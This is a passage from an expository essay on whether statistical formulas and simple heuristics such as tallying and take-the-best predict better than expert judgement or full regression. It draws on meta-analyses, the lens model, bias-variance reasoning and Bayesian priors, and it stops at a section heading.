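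*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) takes two rules for a fair comparison from Meehl's book. The expert and the formula must have the same facts, and the formula must not benefit from overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data so closely that predictions of new cases get worse. Researchers can guard against overfitting by testing the formula on new people, fixing the weights in advance as Burgess did, or using a very large sample.

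Researchers have often broken the first rule, nearly always in the expert's favour. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from only an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had these and also personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades as well as the equation did, but were less accurate for men.

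### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, and includes English-language studies since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour. Each study had to test a human judge and a mechanical method on the same people and report how accurate each was. The mechanical method could have the same facts as the judge or only some of them, and in most of the studies the judge had more.

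They found 136 studies. Mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 63, the judge was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. A clear difference meant one about as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl, who reported an early version of the analysis, looked for a feature shared by the eight exceptions, such as a type of prediction or profession, and found none. The judges' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formulas.

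So the formula seldom predicts worse than the experts, but in nearly half of the studies it does not predict clearly better either. Grove and Meehl count those ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less than experts. Cost is a sensible way to choose between two methods, but it does not show which is more accurate.

Critics also object that the 136 studies are not a random sample of the predictions people make, since researchers can test a formula only where they can build one. Dawes and colleagues reply that nobody has found a field where experts reliably beat formulas, "and not for want of trying". Their reply is convincing for tasks like those in the studies, but experts and formulas can't be compared on questions that nobody has put into a form a formula can answer.

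Later reviews looked at narrower fields. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) examined predictions about counselling and mental health. Recht reports that, of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of job applicants, employees and students. It measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

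| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten would lose about a quarter of the selection system's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires if experts, rather than a formula, combined the facts to predict job performance. The experts studied knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used.

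The formulas' advantage is less secure for some of the other outcomes, and it disappears for two of the five under the strictest correction for overfitting. The near tie in the last row depends heavily on one study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula only .54. The other two studies average about .47 for the formulas and .38 for the experts. The small study's result could be a fluke, or the teachers may have known something important about their students that the formula left out.

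### Where doctors hold their own

Formulas have done less well against doctors making a diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and pneumonia. They included only rules that had been tested on patients other than those used to create them. They compared how many patients the rules and the doctors cleared of the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it.

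In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms. In nine of the 36 comparisons with similar misses, the rule cleared more patients, which would spare some people needless tests.

Much of the difference between rules and doctors came from how readily each cleared patients. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, the PERC checklist cleared 24%, of whom 1.3% had a clot. Doctors cleared 67%, of whom 3.0% had one. The checklist would be preferable where missed clots are the main concern, while the doctors' judgment might be preferable where unnecessary scans are. These results don't show that either method is better at distinguishing patients with clots from those without.

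These doctors had also examined their patients, so they often had facts that the rule lacked. Dawes and colleagues had earlier noticed that exceptions to Meehl's finding tended to come from medicine and to involve doctors with this kind of extra information. In one exception, a specialist who had seen the patient in intensive care predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Its successor, APACHE-III, later predicted survival better than doctors did. So the doctors may have predicted better because they had better information, not because they combined it better.

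The evidence is poor. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the faults did not all favour the same side. In two studies of ankle injuries, for example, the doctors' judgement would have sent fewer people for X-rays than the rule. But those doctors probably knew that their patients could have an X-ray anyway, so they could say one was unnecessary without consequence. In a randomised trial where the doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, they X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they relied on their own judgement and 79% when they applied the rule.

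### Why the formula wins

Unlike a formula, people do not always give the same answer to the same facts. Kuncel and colleagues describe judges who give more weight to past achievements for one candidate than for the next. Such shifts would improve predictions if they reflected insight into the candidates, but most seem to be noise.

People may also give facts the wrong weights. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn studied pathologists who examined tissue samples from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated each sample on nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

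A formula's weights usually come from comparing past cases with their outcomes, but experts may never learn how their cases turned out. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against their clients' lives years later, and keep records good enough to avoid remembering those diagnoses as more accurate than they were. Formulas can also predict well with quite crude weights, as Burgess's method of giving one point per fact suggests.

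Formulas can predict better than experts without being very accurate. In a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, the interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to what the prisoners did in the year after release, with a highest correlation of .06. A formula using the type of offence, past convictions and prison misconduct reached .22, but this still explained only about 5% of the variation in parolees' outcomes. Much of what decides such cases, such as which old friends a man meets in his first week out, happens after the prediction.

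### A judge against a model of the judge

Judgemental bootstrapping can show how much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency and how much from better weights, which most comparisons can't. Researchers ask a judge to rate, say, 100 applicants, and then build a formula whose weights best reproduce those ratings from the facts in each file. They test both the judge and the formula against what the applicants went on to do. The formula has never been fitted to outcomes, so its weights reflect only the judge's ratings. If it predicts better than the judge, it does so because it applies the judge's own policy more consistently.

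The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, expresses this as an equation. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give it in this form:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcomes.
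- R_s measures how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's predictions, and so how consistent the judge is.
- G measures how well the judge's usual weights agree with the best ones.
- C measures whether the judge's departures from those usual weights contain any insight that the best weighted sum lacks.

Suppose R_e is .6, R_s is .8, G is .9 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is then .9 × .6 × .8, or about .43. The imitation is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is .9 × .6, or .54, and the best formula reaches .60. In this invented case, inconsistency lowers the judge's accuracy by .11 and imperfect weights lower it by another .06. C would have to be about .23 for the judge to match the imitation. In earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, C is usually zero or very close to it.

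Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies, with 52 prediction tasks, that compared judges with formulas that imitated them. On average, the formulas' predictions had a correlation with the outcomes .07 higher than the judges' did. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks as wins for the formula, but their rounded results show it ahead in 35, level in 6 and behind in 11. Some of the biggest gains, of .73 and .67, came from a single study of eight students guessing other students' attitudes. In two other studies, clinicians guessed people's IQ from inkblot tests, and the clinicians did better in one while the formulas did better in the other.

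The average gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error, which they could do for most of the tasks, the overall gain rose to .23 and was larger for experts than for novices. So consistency alone probably helps, but it's unclear how much, or whom it helps most. Kaufmann and Wittmann also left out studies in which judges got feedback as they went along, so their results do not apply to people who can learn that way.

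Inconsistency doesn't appear to have been the problem for Einhorn's pathologists. In a related 1974 study of three pathologists, which Kaufmann and Wittmann include, a formula imitating the pathologists did no better than they did. If the two studies describe the same kind of judgement, the pathologists were using the wrong weights, and only a comparison with actual survival could correct those weights.

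### The broken leg

The best-known objection to formulas, which comes from Meehl himself, is that they can leave out a rare fact that matters more than everything they include. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay at home, but the table doesn't include broken legs. Experts often feel that their work is full of such cases.

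Meehl accepted that a person can notice things a formula misses, but he proposed recording each claim by a clinician that a case is different and later checking how often such claims were right. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling the formula means giving the opposite answer, so it helps only if the clinician is right more than half the time on the cases chosen. A clinician who overrules the formula 20 times and is right 8 times has corrected 8 errors and created 12.

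In the few early studies that tested this, people did not choose well. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1986) asked people to pick baseball's most valuable player from pairs of candidates, and correctly told them that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they picked the candidate from the higher-placed team less often. Both groups would have done better by always picking that candidate.

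Robyn Dawes found that a formula based on grades and test scores could have rejected 55% of the applicants turned down by the psychology department's admissions committee at the University of Oregon, without rejecting anyone the committee accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed this screen, but he secretly included applicants who had failed it and seemed to have special strengths. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was someone with similar strengths and better scores. This shows that the formula matched the committee's judgment about whom to reject, but not that the rejected applicants would have done badly.

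Dawes and colleagues also point out that researchers can add a new fact to the formula, even an interviewer's overall impression, and find out whether it improves the predictions. This does not work for a fact that turns up once in ten thousand cases, because there will never be enough data to estimate its weight. But we can predict without such data that a man who has just broken his leg will probably skip the cinema. It seems reasonable to overrule a formula when a fact is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive by itself, but not because of a vague sense that an applicant is special.

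Human involvement does not always make a formula worse. Sanders and colleagues found five comparisons between a rule alone and doctors who could see the rule's result and depart from it. In two, the doctors missed fewer cases while clearing a similar share of patients. In another two, the rule cleared more patients without missing more cases. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) studied business forecasts in a setting where managers had information that the model lacked, and recommended "50% model and 50% manager". Averaging also limits the damage from a bad hunch, unlike letting people overrule the formula freely. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, later collected 27 randomised trials of care with and without diagnostic rules, but judged most of the trials to have a high or uncertain risk of bias on at least half of the points they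 checked.

### A contest scored by averages

Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher, argues that statistical rules win "almost by definition" because of how Meehl set up the comparison. It requires a small set of possible outcomes, facts in a form that a machine can read, and a score averaged over many cases.

His argument uses Wald's decision theory. Take everyone who has the same facts on file, and let q be the share of them for whom the event happens. Suppose a forecaster gives each of them the probability p. A common penalty for probability forecasts, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty for the group is then:

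q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last part, q × (1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. The rest is smallest when p equals q, so the best forecast for each person is the rate for people with the same facts. If 30% of parolees with a certain record reoffend, a forecaster who gives each of them a 30% chance has an average penalty of .21. One who gives 10% or 50% at random, equally often, has an average penalty of .25, even though the forecasts average 30%. To do better than .21, a forecaster would have to tell these parolees apart, which would take a fact that is not in the file.

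Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of score fixes what the best method will be. His proof shows that an expert with no extra facts cannot beat the best possible rule, chosen with full knowledge of the outcomes. But real formulas rely on past rates, and Recht lists ways they fail, such as missing data, badly chosen facts and populations that change. He notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within a few years. An expert with a good sense of the true rates could beat a poor or outdated formula. Only evidence can show whether experts usually do, and the proof does not show that a tally as crude as Burgess's would predict as well as two psychiatrists.

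Scoring by averages is harder to avoid than Recht's closing remarks suggest. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, the circumstances of that delinquent's own life determine whether he will reoffend. In 1952 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint by writing that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from past patients either. A patient who has to choose between two methods, and knows of nothing that sets her apart from other patients, has good reason to prefer the method that is right more often.

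Recht is more persuasive about the other two conditions. Many expert tasks have no short list of possible answers, and Meehl thought clinical skill was indispensable for those. A formula can estimate whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide, but someone first has to get the patient to talk, decide what to ask and think of what might help. Recht also worries that institutions will force open questions into a form that a formula can handle, and overlook anything the score leaves out. A parole board might care about a prisoner's family as well as the risk of another crime, but a formula that predicts only reoffending can't be used to decide how to weigh the two.

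### What these comparisons do not test

All this research compares a formula with a person who combines the facts mentally. Hardly any of it compares the same people's reasoning before and after they state their assumptions. The results are therefore good evidence for mechanical prediction but only indirect evidence for explicit reasoning.

A rule can be mechanical without its reasoning being explicit. One of the 25 rules in Sanders and colleagues' 2015 review was derived using a neural network, a type of program whose workings are hard to put into words, so a doctor could not easily say why the rule gives the answer it does. In bootstrapping, a statistician works out the weights from the judge's past ratings. The judge does not have to state anything, and may be surprised by the weights. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) that clinicians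 may have little insight into how they really decide. If so, a formula based on the reasons they list could differ from their actual judgement, and might be better or worse than it.

Shalizi also argues that even if the risk scores courts use are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, so people can criticise and improve them. This is true only of scores that people can inspect, and critics have complained that some scores for predicting reoffending are opaque.

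In many of the medical studies, doctors filled in a form listing the relevant signs and symptoms before giving their own opinion. Sanders and colleagues think this may have made the doctors more accurate, which would help explain why the rules so rarely beat them. These forms are the nearest thing to a test of stating assumptions, but the researchers added them to collect data for the rule, and the review did not compare doctors who used a form with doctors who did not.

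## Can a rule that ignores information beat a full calculation?

Burgess's parole count gave one point to every favourable fact, although some facts must have predicted reoffending better than others. With enough records, a statistician could have calculated a separate weight for each. But since the 1970s, researchers have found many tasks in which rules at least as crude as Burgess's predict new cases better than methods that weigh all the information. Some psychologists concluded that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself. Their critics have proved that two of the best-known rules are extreme versions of Bayesian methods, and found that less extreme versions predict even better.

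### Which city is larger?

Suppose someone has to say whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, used questions like this to test simple rules on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. They had nine yes-or-no facts about each city. Psychologists call such facts cues, and measure how well each one works by its cue validity:

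v = R / (R + W)

R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the right city, and W is the number in which it points to the wrong one. Pairs that the cue doesn't separate don't count. The validity of having a top-league football team was .87, so when only one of two cities had a team, that city was larger 87% of the time.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
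| Exposition site | .91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | .87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | .78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | .77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | .75 | no | yes |
| University | .71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | no | no |
| In the former East Germany | .51 | no | no |

Take-the-best is a rule with three parts:

1. Search: look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
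2. Stopping: stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Decision: choose the city that this cue favours. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

Here the top four cues don't help. The fifth, being a state capital, favours Hamburg, so a person following the rule stops searching and chooses Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million people and Cologne about 950,000. The licence plate code favours Cologne, but a person following the rule would not look it up.

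Tallying uses different search, stopping and decision rules. The person looks up cues in any order, stops when none are left, and chooses the city with more points in its favour. Hamburg and Cologne have five points each, so the person has to guess.

Both rules can also be wrong. Stuttgart had a football team and Essen did not, and Stuttgart led by six points to five, so both rules favour Stuttgart, but Essen had about 47,000 more people.

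A person who tallies ignores how valid each cue is, and a person who uses take-the-best ignores every cue after the first one that favors one option. Neither allows for overlap between cues, which would occur if, for example, most state capitals also had universities. Multiple regression, the usual full calculation, takes account of all this by finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to past outcomes.

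### Dawes and equal weights

Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, connects Dawes's interest in simple methods with a case from a psychiatric ward. A patient believed he was growing breasts. The staff took this for a delusion, debated its cause, and suspected the recent death of a parent. After six weeks someone asked him to take off his shirt and found that he was growing breasts.

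*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports comparisons that Dawes and his colleague Corrigan made between human judges and several kinds of formula. Some formulas imitated the judges, as in judgemental bootstrapping. Others used equal weights, or random weights with the direction of each fact fixed beforehand, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes.

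| Outcome predicted | Judges | Imitation of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights did better than the judges and the models that imitated them every time, and better than regression at predicting how students would do. Regression did clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, where it had 861 cases and 11 test scores. To predict grades, it had only 90 students and 10 facts about each. Dawes estimated that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per fact before its weights predict better than equal ones.

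Equal weights work because quite different weights often give similar answers. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated facts on the same scale, and one formula counts Y twice as heavily as X while another does the reverse. Their scores still correlate at .80, or at .93 if X and Y correlate at .5. So slightly wrong weights reduce accuracy only a little, but counting a fact in favor when it should count against can reduce it a lot. The facts must be on a common scale first, because if you add a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5, the grades barely affect the total.

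These results also weaken the idea that formulas that imitate judges succeed because they capture the judge's sense of what matters most. If that were the reason, such formulas should predict better than ones with random weights, but in Dawes's examples they mostly didn't. The judges seem to have contributed little to the weights beyond knowing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction.

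People still had to choose which facts to count and whether each counted for or against, and Dawes thought this was where their expertise lay. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which opponents called outlawed "dum-dum" bullets. Both sides argued about particular bullets until two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and separately asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on three measures: stopping a person from shooting back, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the psychologists used equal ones. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set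 of weights would have picked one of those eight. The exact weights mattered much less than stating the goals.

Sometimes a single fact predicted better than experts did. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while a rule based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly. If Dawes singled out this ratio because it had done well, the 80% figure overstates its accuracy.

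### A contest on 20 data sets

The best-known test of such rules is a contest that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published in 1999. They used 20 data sets to pose questions about pairs, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate or which of two houses sold for more. They measured how well each method predicted through cross-validation, fitting the method to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*.

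| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on past cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One reason, cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best at fitting past cases, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new ones, below that of both take-the-best and tallying. Even a rule that searched the cues in random order and used the first one that separated the options came within three points of regression. In talks, Gigerenzer's group used to ask the audience to guess the results before revealing them. Experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

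The gap in information between the rule and regression was somewhat smaller than the 2.4 cues suggest. That figure counts only the cues a person looks up when using the rule. Someone must first go through all the cues in the past cases to find out which are most valid. The researchers also reduced every measurement to a yes or no, according to whether it was above or below the median. Regression therefore couldn't use how much larger one house was than another, a kind of detail it handles well.

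### Why a worse fit can predict better

Regression lost its lead because of overfitting. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to 50 randomly chosen days. A simple curve rises to a peak in summer and falls again, while a more flexible one also follows ups and downs from month to month. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it fitted the 50 days. But when the curves were used to predict the other days of the year, the errors shrank as flexibility increased and then grew, because the most flexible curves had also fitted random variation in the sample.

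Statisticians split a method's average squared error on new cases into three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we fit the method to many different samples from the same source, bias is the gap between the average of those fits and the truth. Variance is how much the fits scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictable part of each new case, which no method can remove. Bias here does not mean prejudice, and a method with no bias can still predict badly.

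For example, suppose a traveller wants to predict tomorrow's temperature in a town where the July average is 20°C. Individual days vary independently around that average with a variance of 36, or about 6 degrees either way. The traveller has readings from four days. Their average has no bias and a variance of 36/4, or 9, so the total error is 0 + 9 + 36 = 45. If the traveller ignores the readings and always predicts 18°C, the bias is 2 degrees and the variance is zero, so the total error is only 4 + 0 + 36 = 40. With 36 days of readings, the variance of their average falls to 1 and the total error to 37, so using the readings is better than always predicting 18°C.

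Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), found that take-the-best works in much the same way. They compared it with a version that differs only in the order of the cues. After each cue, this version recalculates how valid the remaining cues are, given what the earlier ones revealed. This improves the fit to past cases, but on the German cities it made the predictions worse, leaving them about as accurate as those of more complex methods such as decision trees.

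To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments where they knew the true relationship between cues and outcomes. Take-the-best predicted better than the more careful version in one and worse in the other. It had no bias in either, and almost all of the difference in accuracy came from variance. So whether ignoring the overlap between cues improves predictions depends on the environment.

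### The claim that less can be more

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that there is often a point beyond which more information or calculation makes predictions worse, though they don't claim that less information is always better. They say a more complex strategy sometimes gains nothing "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". This is a stronger claim than the usual defense of heuristics, which is that heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy. It also contradicts I. J. Good, who argued in 1967 that it is irrational to have observations on record and not use them.

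They expect this when past cases are few and noisy, because most of the error that a method can reduce then comes from variance. Tallying does well when the best weighted sum would explain at most half of the variation in outcomes, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues are correlated. Take-the-best does well when the cues largely repeat one another. It also gives the same answers as a weighted sum if the weights fall steeply enough. For example, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three weights add up to 7, so those cues can never outweigh the first.

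Nick Chater and colleagues challenged take-the-best in 2003 by testing it on the German cities against a neural network and three other complex methods. It matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities used for learning, which rewards overfitting. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

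Similar results come from business. Many shops treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. Brighton and Gigerenzer report a comparison of rules like this with a statistical model of when customers buy and when they stop. The simple rule was right for 83% of clothing customers and the model for 75%. The figures were 77% and 74% for airline customers, and 77% for both methods for music customers.

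The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but divided his own retirement savings equally between the options. In a comparison with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems, equal division ranked first on one measure of performance, second on another and fifth on a third. None of the optimising methods consistently beat it, even with ten years of data.

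The nine-month rule ignores most of each customer's record, but its cut-off came from experienced managers, who had presumably watched many customers come and go. The statistical model was estimated from 40 weeks of purchases alone, without the benefit of that experience. Simple rules may therefore succeed because of what people already knew when they wrote them, rather than because they leave information out.

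### Tallying as an extreme prior

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love made this argument mathematically by showing that a version of regression turns into tallying as its prior gets stronger.

Score each cue as +1 if it favours the option on the left, −1 if it favours the one on the right, and 0 if it favours neither. Score the outcome, y, as +1 if the left option really is larger and −1 if it is not. Ordinary regression chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that minimise the squared errors on past cases. Ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty for large weights and minimises:

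squared errors + θ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

This has the same effect as giving each weight a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation η. The penalty θ equals σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A smaller η therefore means a stronger prior and a heavier penalty, and a penalty of zero gives ordinary regression.

Parpart and colleagues then assume that the reasoner already knows which way each cue points, so no weight can be negative. Let X be the table of cue scores for all past comparisons, with Xᵀ for the same table turned on its side, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Apart from the cut-off at zero, the posterior for the weights is a bell curve with

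mean = (XᵀX + (σ²/η²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

variance = σ²(XᵀX + (σ²/η²)I)⁻¹

The past cases enter through XᵀX and Xᵀy. As η shrinks, σ²/η² becomes so large that XᵀX hardly matters, so the mean is roughly η²Xᵀy/σ² and the variance roughly η². Dividing every weight by η doesn't change which option gets the higher total. After this division, the mean is ηXᵀy/σ², which shrinks to zero, and the variance is 1. In the limit, the past cases no longer affect the weights, and every cue's weight follows the positive half of the same bell curve, whose average is √(2/π), or about 0.80. If all the weights are equal, choosing the higher total is the same as tallying.

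An invented example shows how this happens. In 20 past comparisons, one cue was right 18 times and another 12 times, and the two cues were uncorrelated. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. With a noise variance of 1, adding a prior with a spread of 0.1 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 to 1. The ratio falls to 1.06 to 1 with a spread of 0.01, and to 1.005 to 1 with a spread of 0.001.

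Take-the-best needs a different model, in which the prior acts on the overlap between cues. Parpart and colleagues make one copy of the outcome for each cue. Each copy has a direct weight for its own cue and cross-weights for all the others, and the prior pulls only the cross-weights towards zero. With no prior, every copy gives the same prediction as ordinary regression. If the prior is infinitely strong, the cross-weights are zero and each copy depends only on its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. Following whichever copy gives the strongest prediction is then the same as using take-the-best.

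This equivalence is looser than the one for tallying. The instruction to follow the strongest prediction does not come from the prior, so Parpart and colleagues had to add it. If the reasoner instead counts how many copies favour each option, the same model produces tallying. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that making several copies of one outcome is artificial.

### Between the extremes

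Regression and the heuristics are thus opposite ends of a scale, and Parpart and colleagues tested the methods in between. They used the same 20 data sets as Czerlinski and her colleagues, gave each method 10, 20 or 115 past comparisons to learn from, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits. Priors of intermediate strength did best in all 20. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that using all of it but giving it less weight is better.

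They also found that the heuristics' lead over regression depended on the amount of data. In judging which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best did better than regression after 20 past comparisons but worse after 100.

The lead also depended on whether the methods had to learn each cue's direction, meaning whether it predicts a higher or lower value. When they had to learn the directions from only 10 or 20 past comparisons, tallying beat regression in 11 of the 20 data sets and take-the-best beat it in 18. When the researchers supplied the directions, regression did better than tallying. Much of regression's trouble with small samples therefore came from getting directions wrong, for example by estimating from a few unusual sales that an extra bedroom lowers the price of a house.

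Anyone can write down and dispute an assumption such as "an extra bedroom does not lower the price", and adding assumptions of this kind improved the full calculation enough to reverse the result. But the test favored the full calculation, because Parpart and colleagues took the directions from the complete data sets, so none of them was wrong. People relying on their general knowledge would make some mistakes.

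### Could anyone know the right prior?

In the traveller's problem, a compromise between the two methods does better than either. Averaging the four readings gave a total error of 45, and always predicting 18°C gave 40. Predicting the midpoint between 18°C and the average of the readings has a bias of 1 degree and a variance of 9/4, so the total error is 1 + 2.25 + 36 = 39.25. Unless the original guess of 18°C is exactly right, some compromise will have a lower total error than both methods.

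The best compromise is hard to find because it depends on how far the guess of 18 is from the town's true average, which the traveller doesn't know. The midpoint is better than both extremes if that distance is between about 1.7 and 5.2 degrees. If the distance is smaller, using the guess alone is better than the midpoint, and if it is larger, using the readings alone is better.

The simulations leave the same gap. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths of prior and found which gave the highest accuracy on the test cases. This shows that each data set had a good intermediate prior, but a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the test cases. They acknowledge that the best strength may also vary between fields. Statisticians often choose it by setting aside part of the past data for testing, but someone with only ten past comparisons has very little to set aside.

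But a prior doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. The traveller's midpoint works for quite a wide range of guesses. In the simulations, the best prior strength for a given data set was also roughly the same with 10, 20 or 115 past comparisons, so a forecaster who handles many similar problems could learn it over time. The case for a simple rule is stronger when the problem is of a new kind, with little data and no record of similar ones.

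The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton showed that simple rules can beat particular complex methods that people actually use, but they also cite ridge regression as a method that predicts better because it accepts some bias. Parpart and colleagues showed that, at least in these data sets, better methods exist, and those methods use all the information. Todd and Gigerenzer report that even in the contest from Gigerenzer's own group, the heuristics did "nearly as well" as sophisticated Bayesian methods, which implies that the Bayesian methods were slightly ahead.

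Researchers also disagree about whether the best possible method is the right standard. Parpart and colleagues set aside the limits on what a mind or computer can calculate. Todd and Gigerenzer object that such standards make ordinary reasoning look defective for failing to do what nobody could do. In chess, for example, every position has a best move, but no player or computer can work it out in a reasonable time. They also tell a story about a philosopher who was always writing about maximising expected utility, but who dismissed a colleague's advice to do so when he could not decide whether to leave Columbia University for another job.

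This objection is stronger for chess and careers than for the 20 data sets. A computer can run ridge regression on a few hundred houses almost instantly, so lack of computing power doesn't justify tallying for a mortgage lender, though it may for a doctor in an emergency.

In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), Jones and Love, two of Parpart's co-authors, warned against reading too much into Bayesian mathematics and asked researchers to distinguish technical advances from contributions to theory. By that standard, the proof about tallying is a technical result. It does not show that people who tally have any prior in mind, or that the brain does anything like ridge regression. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use the heuristics themselves or something closer to the intermediate methods.

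A more recent paper, *The ABC of heuristics*, proposes a standard that better accounts for people's limits. It treats many heuristics as forms of approximate Bayesian computation, in which a person or program simulates what would happen if a hypothesis were true, summarises the result simply, and keeps the hypothesis if the summary is close to what was observed. Repeating this many times gives a rough posterior without the full calculation. In one experiment, people watched parts of a system switch on and off and tried to work out which caused which. A model that compared only simple counts of events matched their answers at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics did, though this doesn't show that the answers were right.

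### Written rules and gut feelings

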